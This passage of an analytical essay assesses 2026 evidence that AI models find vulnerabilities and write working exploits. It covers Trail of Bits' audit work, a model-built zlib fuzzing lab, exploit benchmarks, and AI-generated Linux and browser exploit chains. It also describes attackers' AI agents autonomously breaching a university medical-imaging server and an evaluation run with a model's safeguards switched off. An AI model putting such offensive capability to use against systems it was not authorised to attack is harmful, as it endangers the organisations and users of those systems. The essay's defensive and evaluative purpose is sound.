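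Trail of Bits built an automated checker that, for about $5 a bug, reruns each proof, looks for existing patches and removes duplicates. Guido said the hard part was then working out whether an attacker could exploit the bug in a client's actual system, perhaps by combining it with others. He called models "really bad at exploitability testing" and complained that they exaggerated severity.

A model that rates every bug critical is bad at judging which bugs are useful, but it might still produce a working exploit if it can test many attempts on a practice machine. Guido himself mentioned that Pwn2Own, a contest for working exploits, had stopped taking entries that week after receiving more than 100. He did not say how many entrants had used AI, but he took the number of entries as a sign that people could now produce attacks faster than anyone could process them.

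He also saw a limit to what models could find. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had found and fixed about 300 flaws in eight to ten months using various tools. When Stenberg then ran Mythos, it reported five bugs, and he accepted only one, which was of low severity. The earlier tools may have left few bugs for Mythos to find.

### Patch the Planet

Trail of Bits and OpenAI announced Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on an open-source project, using OpenAI's models to look for bugs, then works with the maintainers on fixes. In the first week, Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, submitted 64 sets of code changes and filed 51 public issues. Maintainers had already accepted 37 of the changes. Some of these added tests or features rather than fixing security flaws.

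One of the week's methods started from old vulnerabilities. The system extracted the pattern behind each published flaw, searched other projects for similar mistakes, and passed the candidates to agents that tried to reject them. Engineers then checked the remaining candidates by hand. Another method gave the same input to several programs that implement the same standard and looked for differences in their behaviour. Both methods give a model a more concrete starting point than a general request to find bugs.

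The firm concluded that "finding the bugs is now the easy part". The harder work was confirming each bug, rating it correctly, writing a patch that maintainers would accept, and coordinating disclosure. Later figures fit that description. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues across 72 codebases. It had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had merged 472, or 23% of the issues reported. The other 1,376 issues, about twice the number patched, were still waiting for a patch, though some backlog is normal in a growing programme.

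Most of that work falls only on defenders, since attackers don't have to write patches or persuade maintainers. Attackers need a useful flaw and a way to exploit it, and we can't tell from the slogan how hard that remains.

The firm has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells audits and gains if customers believe that bugs are plentiful and expert judgement is scarce. Guido told the AI Council audience that he expected Trail of Bits to provide "a ton of value" by judging exploitability. He also presented the firm's access to restricted cyber models as an advantage over competitors, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them. Trail of Bits also sponsored Risky Bulletin's *Trail of Bits and OpenAI patch the planet* (2026), Guido's June interview about the programme.

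In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its frontier models produce many false positives and said that Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. OpenAI sells these models and has little reason to exaggerate how much supervision they need, so its account is useful support for Trail of Bits's case.

### The zlib fuzzing lab

Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes one example from the programme. Engineers asked the model to find a particularly dangerous class of bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library, but did not tell it how. The model chose fuzzing over further source code review because reviewers had already examined the code so thoroughly.

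GPT-5.5-Cyber built versions of zlib with memory checkers, turned existing tests into starting inputs, and wrote harnesses for about a dozen parts of the library. It also compiled zlib with unusual settings to reach code that the normal version leaves out. Zlib had already been fuzzed publicly, but the model's most successful harness recreated operating conditions that the standard harness did not. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks to do this by hand.

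Buttercup had used the same kinds of tools, but its engineers had set the order of the steps in advance, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber determined the order itself.

The model also showed some judgement about severity. Early on, it found a real crash that could happen only if another program used zlib in an extraordinarily unlikely way. It recorded the crash as unreachable and moved on to find several more serious bugs. This was better judgement than Guido's remarks about exploitability would suggest, although engineers had written strict rules into its goal about what counted as a finding. It is also a single example, so it doesn't show how often the model would judge severity correctly.

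Trail of Bits wrote that the model worked "without hand-holding", while OpenAI wrote that engineers used repeated runs, set the objectives and refined the prompts. Both accounts could be accurate if the engineers left the technical choices to the model, but experts still guided the day's work. The two-to-three-week figure used for comparison was an estimate, not from a timed trial.

Trail of Bits concluded from the zlib case that the "moat" that kept casual attackers from running custom fuzzing campaigns was "mostly gone", because a low-skilled attacker could now set a goal and supervise the model. But nobody in the zlib case was a low-skilled attacker, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was not open to everyone. A fair test would have given novices a model they could obtain and counted how many found something new.

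Even if novices could do it, the claim is only about fuzzing. GPT-5.5-Cyber produced inputs that triggered flaws, with memory-checker output as evidence. In the thumbnail example, this is equivalent to finding photographs that make the program write outside its allotted space, with all the later steps of an attack still to be done. The zlib case is good evidence that fuzzing expertise matters less than it did, but almost no evidence about exploit-writing expertise.

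### Agents that build audit tools

Agents were also changing how auditors could prepare for audits. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes preparing to audit the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs of the results. Part of its core library was written in a custom assembly language that had almost no tools. The firm had six months before the code was ready, so it used agents to build them.

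Claude produced a working prototype of a tool for navigating the code within a few days. Agents then built a static analysis engine and a decompiler, which translates low-level instructions into a more readable form. The decompiler took months and more than 100 AI-written updates. Engineers alternated between Claude for development and Codex for review, and had agents compare decompiled procedures with the originals to catch errors.

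The tools found real vulnerabilities, including an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal account holders' funds. Agents also helped write 95 proofs, in the proof checker Lean, that parts of the library were correct. Such proofs can rule out certain mistakes entirely, which fuzzing cannot do.

Toucan failed in 2023 partly because Codex could not reason reliably about ordinary Solidity code. Three years later, agents were building useful tools for a language that Dahlgren's team had never seen. That is a larger change than finding more bugs per week, but it is still a gain in finding and preventing flaws.

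### From crashes to working exploits

Trail of Bits reported later in 2026 that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found three zero-days on its own and chained them into a working exploit. Outside tests give a better idea of how general such abilities are.

*ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, tests the step left undone in the zlib case. In each task, an agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must develop a working exploit. The flaws are in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Both still had some success with common defences switched on. Even Mythos Preview failed on most tasks despite being given the triggering input, though some of the flaws may be impractical to exploit.

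In June 2026, OpenAI reported 24 exploits that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. By November it had 948, all from a single run with an unreleased cyber model, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The run cost about $1.2 million in model use, or $1,279 per exploit. Buttercup had cost about $1,400 per flaw in the 2025 final, without producing any exploits.

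OpenAI's system tested exploitability by trying to write the exploit. Of the 1,724 vulnerabilities it reproduced, 55% led to full control of the machine. This largely answers Guido's complaint about exploitability testing, at least for Linux, where a script can check whether the attack worked. It doesn't answer his harder question about a particular client's system. The exploits also require the attacker to already be running code on the machine, so each is only one step in an attack.

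Browser attacks require more steps. In October, Anthropic said an unreleased model had combined four flaws to break out of Chrome on an ordinary Mac as soon as a user opened a web page. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) confirmed that Google had credited Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, but noted that outsiders could not check how much of each exploit the model had built alone. Anthropic acknowledged only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The model also produced a Safari exploit that could read data from other websites, which Apple fixed in an iOS update. The exploit came close to the kind of iOS work that Guido said in 2023 was beyond AI, though it didn't take over the phone.

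AI-assisted exploit development may not require an unreleased model. The Hacker News reported in *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) that the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit that combined three flaws in six days. XBOW's staff are specialists, so their success is stronger evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it replaces them.

The best evidence on reliability came in December, from the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It used a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than about a 5% chance of doing that. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*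 (2026).

The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that a setup error gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. Twelve attempts on one network also can't show how often the model would succeed against different companies. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors across a long attack will usually defeat an AI system, because the model had time to notice failures and try something else.

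### Exploits in attackers' hands

Guido's forecast depended on what attackers would do, and evidence about that was accumulating too. In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thought it might have prevented that by finding the exploit first.

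Amazon reported a clearer case in November. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) described how hackers, probably linked to China, used AI agents to attack a university server in September. The hackers chose the target and goal but left the methods to the agents. The agents found a previously unknown flaw and could write files to the server after about 11 minutes. In a later session, they gained full control. Amazon could reconstruct the attack because the hackers had left their control panel online without a password.

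The flaw was easy to exploit because the software required no login by default and did not check where it saved uploaded files. The agents therefore had no memory defences to overcome. The case shows that AI can carry out a real zero-day attack from discovery to control, but not that attackers can now do the same to a modern browser. The target also fits Guido's forecast well, since a university's medical-imaging server is far from the small group of targets that he said had needed to worry about zero-days.

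That month, Google reported that an AI framework had autonomously weaponised flaws in real attacks. In *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, Arghire (2026) added that criminal groups and more advanced attackers were increasingly using AI, including multi-agent systems that speed up intrusions. Such systems could be dangerous even if they used only known flaws, which was the possibility that most worried Brown and Khlaaf in 2023.

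In October, the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months (reported in Geller (2026), *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). That is close to Guido's forecast, although hackers can become more dangerous without using zero-days.

Guido's 12 months run until spring 2027. Google counted 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January, and the number it classed as high-risk rose from 131 to 350. Attackers therefore had many more flaws to choose from, but by early December the only public evidence that "many more companies" were suffering zero-day attacks was a handful of cases.
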